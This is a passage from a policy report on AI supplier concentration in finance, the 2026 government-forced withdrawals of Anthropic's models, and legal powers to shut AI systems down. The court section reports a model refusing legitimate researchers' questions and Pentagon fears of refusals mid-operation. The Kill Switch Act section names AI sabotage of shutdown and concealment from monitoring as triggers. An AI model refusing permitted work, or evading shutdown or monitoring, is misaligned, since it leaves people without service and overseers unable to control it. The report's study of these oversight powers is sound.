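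The European Central Bank (ECB) had reached a similar conclusion eight days earlier. Its researchers found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). If one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another uses the same model to assess loans, a supervisor might see little in common between the two services, but withdrawing the model would interrupt both.

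About a fifth of the major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside suppliers, according to ECB figures reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share, and most of those did little damage. The figures cover technology suppliers in general, so they show that depending on outside suppliers causes disruption, but they don't measure how much of it involves AI.

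The ECB does not think banks should simply avoid large suppliers. These companies often have early access to the AI models that are best at finding security holes, and the experts to use them. A small bank that ran all its own systems might depend on fewer outsiders but be easier to attack. The ECB's advice for a serious attack includes telling customers to keep enough cash, a fallback that needs no supplier.

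The October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA gives the best measure of supplier concentration. The three largest suppliers of models through an API accounted for 54% of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud providers for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin. Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* reports that the top three held 44% of "modelling services" and 73% of cloud services in the 2024 survey. Concentration has probably risen, although the two surveys are not strictly comparable. The figures count relationships, so a small trial has the same weight as a model that screens every payment.

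Firms expect to depend more on outside suppliers. Wraight reports that 40% of respondents rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect to do so within one to three years. 81% rely on vendors' assurances and contract terms, so many have to trust their suppliers' account of how the systems work.

In July 2026, the Bank of England advised firms to make sure that critical services could continue if an outside AI system became unavailable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Accelerate the Next Financial Crisis, Bank of England Warns*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, had named concentration among AI suppliers as a possible threat to the financial system in November 2024, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee did the same in April 2025. In October 2025,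 the FSB reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

Regulators agree closely about the danger, but their reports mostly describe what could happen. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work and draw on similar surveys. They know much more about how many firms share suppliers than about how long those firms could operate without them.

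### Shelby's matrix

Shelby offers a way for firms to find this out themselves. For each important service, a firm lists every AI system involved, including any hidden inside purchased software, and rates each system on two scales.

Criticality is how much the service would suffer if the AI system failed. Shelby divides it simply into high and low. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without the system, and it has three classes:

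- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- **Degradable:** the firm could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or a rules engine, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** there is no workable fallback, so the service fails with the AI system.

Together the ratings put each system in one of four tiers:

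| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurance from the provider, plan for exit and continuity, and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI system and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Limit its use and watch that it doesn't spread into critical services |
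| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

(A degradable system of low criticality presumably belongs in Tier 4 as well.)

If a system's fallback exists only on paper, Shelby classes the system as irreducible, whatever the firm's register says.

One of Shelby's three invented examples is an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. It matters a great deal to the service, but the firm's contact centre could cope without it, so the assistant is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a day and the firm can tolerate leaving 1,000 of them until later. The assistant answers 6,000, and the contact centre could handle 9,000 if it dropped its other work, so the firm could switch the assistant off and stay within its tolerance. If the firm later cut the centre's capacity to 5,000 to save money, switching the assistant off would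 leave half the questions unanswered. The assistant would have moved into Tier 1 although nobody had changed it. Shelby thinks the temptation to make such cuts is a greater risk than the assistant's failure.

Another example is a machine-learning model that has replaced a rules engine for monitoring payments. If the firm has dismantled the engine and has no other way to monitor payments, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Shelby would have the firm watch for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy, plan for its loss, and consider keeping a set of fallback rules. Those rules could move the model to Tier 2, but the firm, like the imaginary bank, would also need enough analysts to check what they flag.

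In the last example, a single provider's frontier model runs the customer assistant, several office tools and a system that reads new customers' documents. The firm might manage without any one of these, but losing the provider would stop them all, so Shelby would rate the provider separately, as a possible critical third party, and have engineers make it easier to replace. Adding the uses together can also reveal that a firm has counted the same people twice. If the contact centre plans to borrow 50 staff from the team that checks new customers' documents, and that team needs all 50 for its own plan, both plans could pass separate rehearsals but fail when they are needed on the same day.

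The matrix is a proposal, and Shelby reports no test of it at a real firm. He acknowledges that he asserted the tier boundaries instead of deriving them from data, and that firms will struggle to monitor a model they can reach only through a provider's API. A firm also can't see how many others depend on the same supplier.

A single label may hide other differences too. A bank might manage for a day without its fraud model by asking analysts to work overtime, but not for a month. A model may also be easy to replace when one bank leaves its provider but irreplaceable when every bank does. Firms would learn more from the matrix if they rated each system separately for a short outage, a long outage and a withdrawal that affects the whole sector.

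### Are the existing rules enough?

The FCA thinks its rules cover AI well enough for now. In October 2026 it published examples of good and bad practice without proposing new rules, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs the same month that it was not asking for new powers over AI yet, Legal 500 reports. The FCA already expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallbacks and understand when they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Shelby likewise says that any AI system supporting an important service already falls under the British rules on resilience, and that one supporting a financial service in the EU falls under DORA.

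Financial firms have told British regulators that the current rules don't prevent them from adopting AI safely, though they also wanted closer scrutiny of outside models, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). This is limited support for the current rules, because rules can leave firms free to adopt a model without ensuring that they can stop using it.

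The main evidence on the other side is that only a minority of firms in the October survey had tested their plans for leaving a cloud provider. Banks have used cloud computing for much longer than frontier models, so there is little reason to think they have tested their plans for leaving AI suppliers more thoroughly.

IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, which found that 42% lacked defined "kill switches" for AI models that cross preset boundaries. Only 19% monitored in real time for declining accuracy, and 92% had at least one large language model outside their formal governance. A bank is unlikely to have a fallback for a model that its risk managers don't know about. But the survey came from FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, and SAS sells software for managing AI models, so it gains if banks believe their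 controls are poor. A bank without a defined kill switch may still be able to cut off a model by cancelling its login.

These findings mostly point to poor compliance, since DORA already requires firms to test their exit plans. Knight also broke an existing rule, and the SEC established this only after the firm had lost the money. Supervisors could ask each firm for the date and results of its last exit test without waiting for a new law.

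The case for new rules is stronger for agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). She thought it unrealistic to have a person oversee everything an agent does. Rules that require a fallback still make sense for agents, but they barely specify how quickly a bank must be able to halt one or who must be able to trace what it has done. The EU's trading standards set requirements on both points for algorithms years ago and could serve as a model. Few banks let agents make payments or trades yet, so regulators still have time to write such rules before much depends on agents.

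The FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. If firms have to report how long a model was off and what replaced it, regulators will have their first systematic evidence of which fallbacks work.

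## Two forced withdrawals of Anthropic's models in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using all of Anthropic's products. In June an export-control directive led Anthropic to cut off every customer from its two newest models for 18 days. These events are rough examples of what social scientists call natural experiments, in this case on removing a frontier model. An outside decision forced a change on people who didn't choose it, so researchers can compare how different groups coped. The examples are rough because most of the evidence comes from officials with a position to defend or from people who would not give their names.

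### The dispute and the order

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the law and the department's own policies already ruled out both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also saw many grey areas in the exceptions and thought it unworkable to argue over individual cases with a private company.

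When the talks failed, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but he allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign companies such as Huawei. He also said no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed this ban to work on defence contracts.

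The order didn't make clear which agencies could take six months, and they interpreted it differently.

### Civilian agencies

FedScoop asked agencies in the first days what they were doing about the order:

| Agency | Use of Claude | First response | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by roughly 100 engineers | Moved engineers to other tools | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok on trial |
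| State Department | One of several models in StateChat, which thousands of staff use for drafting, summaries and translation | Began removing Claude | StateChat's other models |
| Office of Personnel Management | A trial for drafting, summaries and decision support | Stopped soon after the announcement | Hardly needed, because the trial had only begun |
| International Trade Administration | Planned automation of reports and charts | Stopped | Unclear |
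| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access, plus systems that rely on Claude | Switched off department-wide access | Told divisions to identify alternatives |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Chose the six-month phase-out | Unclear |
| Veterans Affairs | Investigating security incidents, through another company's product | Did not answer | Unclear |

The Treasury's engineers had the easiest move, because several companies sell coding tools that do much the same job. A Treasury spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily", but he was speaking for a secretary who had publicly backed the order, and he spoke within days, before the engineers could have discovered much that the new tools lacked. His account is still believable, because few uses of AI seem to have better substitutes.

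Health and Human Services also acted quickly, but only on the easiest part of the withdrawal. It was still waiting for guidance about the applications that relied on Anthropic's technology, and had told its divisions in an internal email not to change them yet.

An agency can depend on a model through other companies. The Veterans Affairs security centre, for example, used a product from Andesite AI, which reached Claude through Amazon's cloud. FedScoop reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount.

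On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's directive, which had been in force for 27 days. The General Services Administration then restored Anthropic to its AI platform and its list of approved contracts. By then the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management had shown that they could stop using Anthropic's models, but NASA still had five months left and never had to prove that it could meet its deadline.

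### The Pentagon's systems

The Pentagon had much more to replace. Anthropic was the only AI company with models running on its classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. xAI had won approval for classified work that same week but had not yet installed its model. The day after the order, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in the campaign.

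A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If he is right, going back to human analysts would have meant considering far fewer targets. But he was speaking from outside the military, and about AI in general rather than Claude.

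On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on defence work. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that Davies alone could grant exemptions, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". She would consider an exemption only for a critical activity where "no viable alternative exists", and the unit requesting it had to submit a plan for reducing the risks.

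This rule is reasonable for a dispute about contract terms. But if a model had a dangerous fault, the rule would keep it in the most critical work, where people most need protection. Davies's own memo warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the products, with potentially catastrophic results for soldiers.

In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Claude was hardest to replace in Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Developers had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as install another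 model, according to a Reuters source cited in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

Other developers faced losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, expected that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Janes, a defence publisher, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. The Marines may have moved faster than other parts of the military, or they may only have had to change a plan rather than rebuild a working system.

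### A deadline that kept moving

The six months became seven as the order passed down the hierarchy. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the dates through a series of memos:

| Who set the deadline | When | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies, first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies, second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
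| Air Force Research Laboratory, for its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

Davies's two memos were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. She signed it a week after Lin's injunction, so lawyers may have asked for the change. The second memo also restarted the 180-day period.

The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, after 49 of the 180 days had passed. The order was less than a page long. None of this delay came from the difficulty of replacing a model, so an institution that wants to stop using one quickly also has to write its orders quickly or in advance.

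The laboratory's contractors had until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and another month to remove them. Even reporting every use was hard, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor might not know that an application it had bought sent requests to Claude.

Finding replacements also took time. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

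### When did the Pentagon stop?

On 10 September, Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish the move by the end of the month.

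On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people told its reporters that Claude was still widely used. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of the BBC's report, staff were using Claude as late as the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Several sources also described Claude as part of Maven.

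Michael and the BBC's sources can't both be entirely right about Maven. Michael had a reason to make the migration look quick, and he gave no figures except the 90%. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who might have known only part of the system or been describing an earlier stage. Michael could also have meant that only the main workloads had moved, with some users left on Claude. The BBC spoke to several people, so at least some use probably continued after the August deadline, but their accounts can't show how much.

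The October statement may have been too broad. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he answered "Not for sort of war activities", and not for supply chain activities or the uses Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer doesn't rule out office work, although he may just have been speaking loosely.

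If the October statement is correct, removal took at most 220 days, or about seven months, from Hegseth's announcement. That is slow for an emergency but much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had predicted for certification alone. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals, and its contractors may tend to be pessimistic.

Opinions differ on how well the replacements work. Michael said that soldiers on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. In March an IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right, because the models changed in between.

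Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. Most of that gap probably comes from the limits of the government systems rather than the choice of model. The official complained that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform had no API and didn't let staff build agents or connect it to their email.

### Reluctance to comply

Some government staff spent part of the seven months waiting to see whether the order would last. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Other officials were considering how to remove Claude so that they could bring it back quickly. One official said staff were complying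 because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

Waiting can be sensible. Suppose an agency would spend $2 million to move to another model and $1 million to move back, and its officials see a 50% chance that the order will lapse before the deadline. If the agency moves at once, it will spend $2.5 million on average, because half the time it will also pay to move back. If it waits until just before the deadline, it will spend $1 million on average. Even if rushing doubles the cost of moving, waiting is still cheaper, at $2 million on average.

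The calculation leaves out any harm the model does in the meantime. Officials who thought Claude was the best tool they had would have estimated that harm as close to zero. They would have had more reason to hurry if they had seen Claude endanger an operation.

Contractors split in the same way. Some defence technology companies soon dropped Claude, Capital Brief reported, while others waited to see how the dispute would end, according to Harris and Cho. Waiting was riskier for contractors than for federal employees, because contractors could lose their defence contracts. The designation took effect immediately, Fortune (2026) reported, although the Pentagon gave itself six months.

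Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's argument in court that the government contradicted itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. The six months show that officials preferred to accept the risk for a while, but not that they thought it was small, because the Pentagon needed time to replace Claude either way.

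### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in two courts. Lin, in California, heard the case about a law on military procurement, along with the challenge to the president's wider order. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which also lets agencies exclude suppliers.

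On 27 August, the day of Hegseth's original deadline, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She cancelled the designation under the procurement law, permanently blocked it, and blocked Hegseth's directive that defence contractors stop doing business with the company. She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies make decisions. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

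On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of FASCSA in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges still took them into account.

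Both rulings can stand because the two laws have different tests. The procurement law applies only if a supplier has bad motives, and the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had none. The court held that FASCSA does not require bad motives, though the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought it did.

In Washington, the Pentagon argued partly from its operational dependence on Claude. It feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. That danger is greatest when a unit has no other way to do the work, so a second model or a team of trained analysts would reduce it without changing Anthropic's terms. Michael came close to this view in September, when he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

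The rulings clearly affected civilian agencies, since the March injunction brought Claude back to the government's AI platform. Their effect on the Pentagon is harder to see. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case, so Pentagon staff remained under orders to remove Claude. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban a week after Lin's August ruling, despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A week later, Michael reported that the removal was 90% complete. The best evidence of slow-rolling dates from March, when no court had ruled and officials were betting on a settlement.

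Officials still can't be sure the removal is final. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

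In the meantime, a contractor may use Claude for its civilian customers but must keep it out of defence work. One that runs the same software for both has to maintain two versions or stop using Claude entirely.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June withdrawal was much more abrupt. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure on the same day. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling them for every customer.

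The directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but switching off both models for everyone was presumably the only way to be sure of complying at once. A company that sells access over the internet usually knows which customers are paying but much less about the individuals using the service. A customer in Ohio, for example, might employ a Canadian engineer. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic then made the models available again.

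Most customers of Fable 5 probably lost little. The model had been available to them for three days, and an institution that takes months to test a model is unlikely to have moved an important service to it in that time. The directive covered only the two new models, so customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Conditions for a rollback were nearly ideal, because the old version still worked and nobody had yet rewritten prompts or let staff go.

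Users of Mythos 5 had fewer alternatives. Anthropic had limited access to the model's predecessor, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In May Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" for the same reason. A defender who loses such a model for 18 days might miss a hole that an attacker then finds, and might never know that the model would have caught it. But these organisations had defended their networks without any Mythos model until April.

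One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff used Claude tools, including Mythos models, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic disabling Mythos 5 for all customers in June. The staff might have used Mythos Preview during those weeks or had separate access, or the source might have been generalising.

The same directive could do far more damage a year after a model's release. If the thinly staffed benefits office had come to rely on Fable 5 and its older model was no longer available, 18 days without AI would cause about 12.6 million case-days of delay in the queue model. The office would then need another 216 days to clear the backlog. A quick switch to a rival model would again avoid almost all of this. The well-staffed office would have 1.6 million case-days of delay even with no other AI model to use.

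### What made removal easy or hard?

| | Civilian agencies | Pentagon | Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | From none to six months | Six months, later extended to seven | Little or none |
| Depth of integration | Mostly assistants, coding tools and trials | Part of intelligence and targeting software | Three days of use |
| Substitutes | Rival tools, some already installed | No other model running on classified systems at first | Older Claude models and rivals, but fewer for Mythos 5 |
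| Duration | 27 days until a court blocked the order | Up to 220 days until the Pentagon announced that it had stopped | 18 days until Anthropic could restore the models |

The length of notice explains little of the difference in how hard agencies found the withdrawal. The Pentagon had the most warning and the most difficulty, while the Office of Personnel Management needed no warning. The notice was long partly because Trump expected some agencies to need a phase-out. Notice would still matter a great deal between two agencies with equally deep integration, but there is no such pair in these events.

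Deep integration and a lack of substitutes could each explain why Claude was harder to remove from some systems than others, but they are hard to separate because the Pentagon had both problems. The closest thing to a fair comparison is between StateChat and Maven, which both use Palantir's software. StateChat already had several models, and staff mostly used it for drafting, summaries and translation. Maven had workflows that developers had built with Claude, on networks where any new model needed special approval. The State Department could remove Claude and keep its chatbot, whereas Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. An agency therefore can't judge how dependent it is on a model just by knowing which contractor supplies the system.

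Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the slow removal showed that such models are not "plug and play". She is probably right about Maven. But the seven months also reflect late orders, officials waiting for a settlement and a war that gave the military good reason not to disturb its systems, so it is unclear how much of that time the engineering took.

Replacing Anthropic's models also depended on rival companies accepting terms that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the order that he shared Anthropic's red lines, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let the military use their tools in any lawful scenario. If they had insisted on Anthropic's exceptions, none of the capable models on the market would have been available on the terms the Pentagon wanted.

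Neither withdrawal shows what happens when a model has to be removed because it has been making mistakes. The February dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and the June directive was about who could use two new models. Nobody had to find and correct thousands of wrong decisions and compensate people while replacing the system responsible. The Pentagon could also leave Claude running until each replacement was ready, which it could not safely do with a model that was feeding false information into its targeting.

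Above all, neither event required an institution to work without AI. Only one supplier's products were off limits, so every organisation could look for a rival or an older model. The Treasury's engineers didn't have to write all their code by hand, and military analysts didn't have to read a month of intelligence reports themselves. The closest case was at the Pentagon, where one official said in March that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official called the change wasteful but didn't say how much longer the work took or how much of it staff left undone.

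## Legal powers to stop AI systems and their limits

The US government forced both withdrawals of Anthropic's models in 2026 through procurement and export rules, because no American statute written for AI lets officials order a company to switch off a system. A few other governments have such powers, and lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed more. Many of these powers either don't cover systems already running or leave the decision to the company that runs them. Where officials or judges can order a stop, the law often requires them to weigh the harm of stopping, and dependence on the system increases that harm.

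### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties:

| Provision | Who acts | What they can or must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The person a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Use a stop button, or something similar, that the provider has to build in | No public authority can order that person to press it |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its own use of a high-risk system that may present a risk | Other deployers can carry on |
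| Articles 79 to 83 | National market surveillance authorities | Make a company correct, withdraw or recall a system | The company may get up to 15 working days to act |
| Article 93 | The European Commission | Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission relies on fines if the provider refuses |

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and those that score people's credit, but the credit category leaves out software that detects financial fraud. The imaginary benefits office would therefore need a model with a stop button, while the imaginary bank's fraud model probably would not. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to these systems yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2027.

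The Act requires the stop button to bring the system to "a halt in a safe state" but does not define a safe state. If an agent is halfway through a batch of payments, a safe state could mean either completing the payments it has already approved or cancelling them.

The deployer's duty to suspend has no exception for services that people depend on. If the benefits office has reason to think that its model may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it has to suspend the model and inform the provider and the authorities. But as Perez points out, the office has to make this judgment itself, while the provider writes the instructions. EU product law counts only risks that go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an office that can't work without its model has a motive to find the risk acceptable.

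National authorities can intervene even if a system complies with the Act, if they find that it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They can order the system withdrawn, which keeps it from reaching new customers, or recalled, which can include disabling it for customers who already have it. If an authority only withdrew the benefits office's model, the model would keep sorting claims. If the authority ordered a recall and gave the company the full 15 working days, the model could sort another 210,000 claims in those three weeks.

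The European Commission's power to recall general-purpose AI models is the closest the EU has to a power to take one out of use, since a recall could affect every service built on the model. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can also have a duty to stop a system whose model it doesn't control. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, legally becomes the system's provider. The company that trained the model may still run it on its own servers. It must cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but mainly to help with certification.

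### Federal policy in the United States

American agencies must stop using high-impact AI systems that don't follow the minimum risk practices OMB set out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. These practices include testing a system before use, monitoring it afterwards and making sure people can intervene.

The memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice, in writing, if following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations or increase the overall risk to safety or rights. This exception is understandable, because a strict rule could cut off a service that veterans or patients need. But an agency that depends on a model has better grounds for a waiver than one that could easily do without it, so the exception is most likely to keep a non-compliant system running where people rely on it most.

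The memorandum binds agencies as users of AI. It doesn't let them order a provider to switch off a model for everyone.

### Two American bills

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government order companies to restrict or shut down their AI systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

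The bill's triggers are sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, a loss of control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A trigger applies only after the incident has happened. The suspected fault in the benefits office would probably not qualify, because it would do $50 million of harm and nobody yet knows whether it is real. Officials might call it a loss of control, which the bill defines broadly, but a model that misreads payslips fits that definition poorly.

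Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and it went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez completed his study. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

California came closer to passing a shutdown law two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering training, the model and every version of it under their control. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

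California and New York have since passed laws that make developers report critical safety incidents. Neither law gives the officials who receive the reports any power to interrupt the model.

### The proposed British power

Britain also lacks a general power to stop an AI system. Its export controls could cover some AI, but they would not directly stop a British company from using British technology, according to Mondaq.

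Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with the campaign group ControlAI to propose an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

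Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June 2026. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed powers similar to those in Sobel's clause, so MPs presumably did not adopt it. He called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Lords still had a list of amendments to consider in late August.

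Using a power to close a British data centre could interrupt services that don't use AI, because the data centre may run many customers' ordinary software alongside the dangerous AI system. Closing it would also do nothing about a model that runs in Virginia and serves British customers over the internet.

### The provider can stop without a court

Providers have much broader powers than governments because customers agree to them by contract. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service if the law prohibits it or if providing it would become materially more expensive. The terms also exclude liability for the customer's losses. These clauses don't require Anthropic to consider whether a hospital or benefits office can cope without the service, although a large customer might negotiate better terms.

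A judge who wanted to stop the benefits office's model would probably have to consider the claimants who would wait longer for money, but the provider could suspend the model under the contract without considering them.

### How many AI laws require a stop?

Perez examined forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, California's law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Only the requirements in the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four documents require suspending a service or taking away a customer's right to use it.

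Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, the companies that develop and provide the AI system must fix, suspend or recall it, and the authorities can require them to suspend or recall it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but no single body is in charge of carrying it out.

The figure of seven in forty understates the strength of the law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and these mostly deal with warning users and helping those in crisis. Another nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, which governments usually can't enforce as law. Of the remaining eighteen, seven have a binding requirement.

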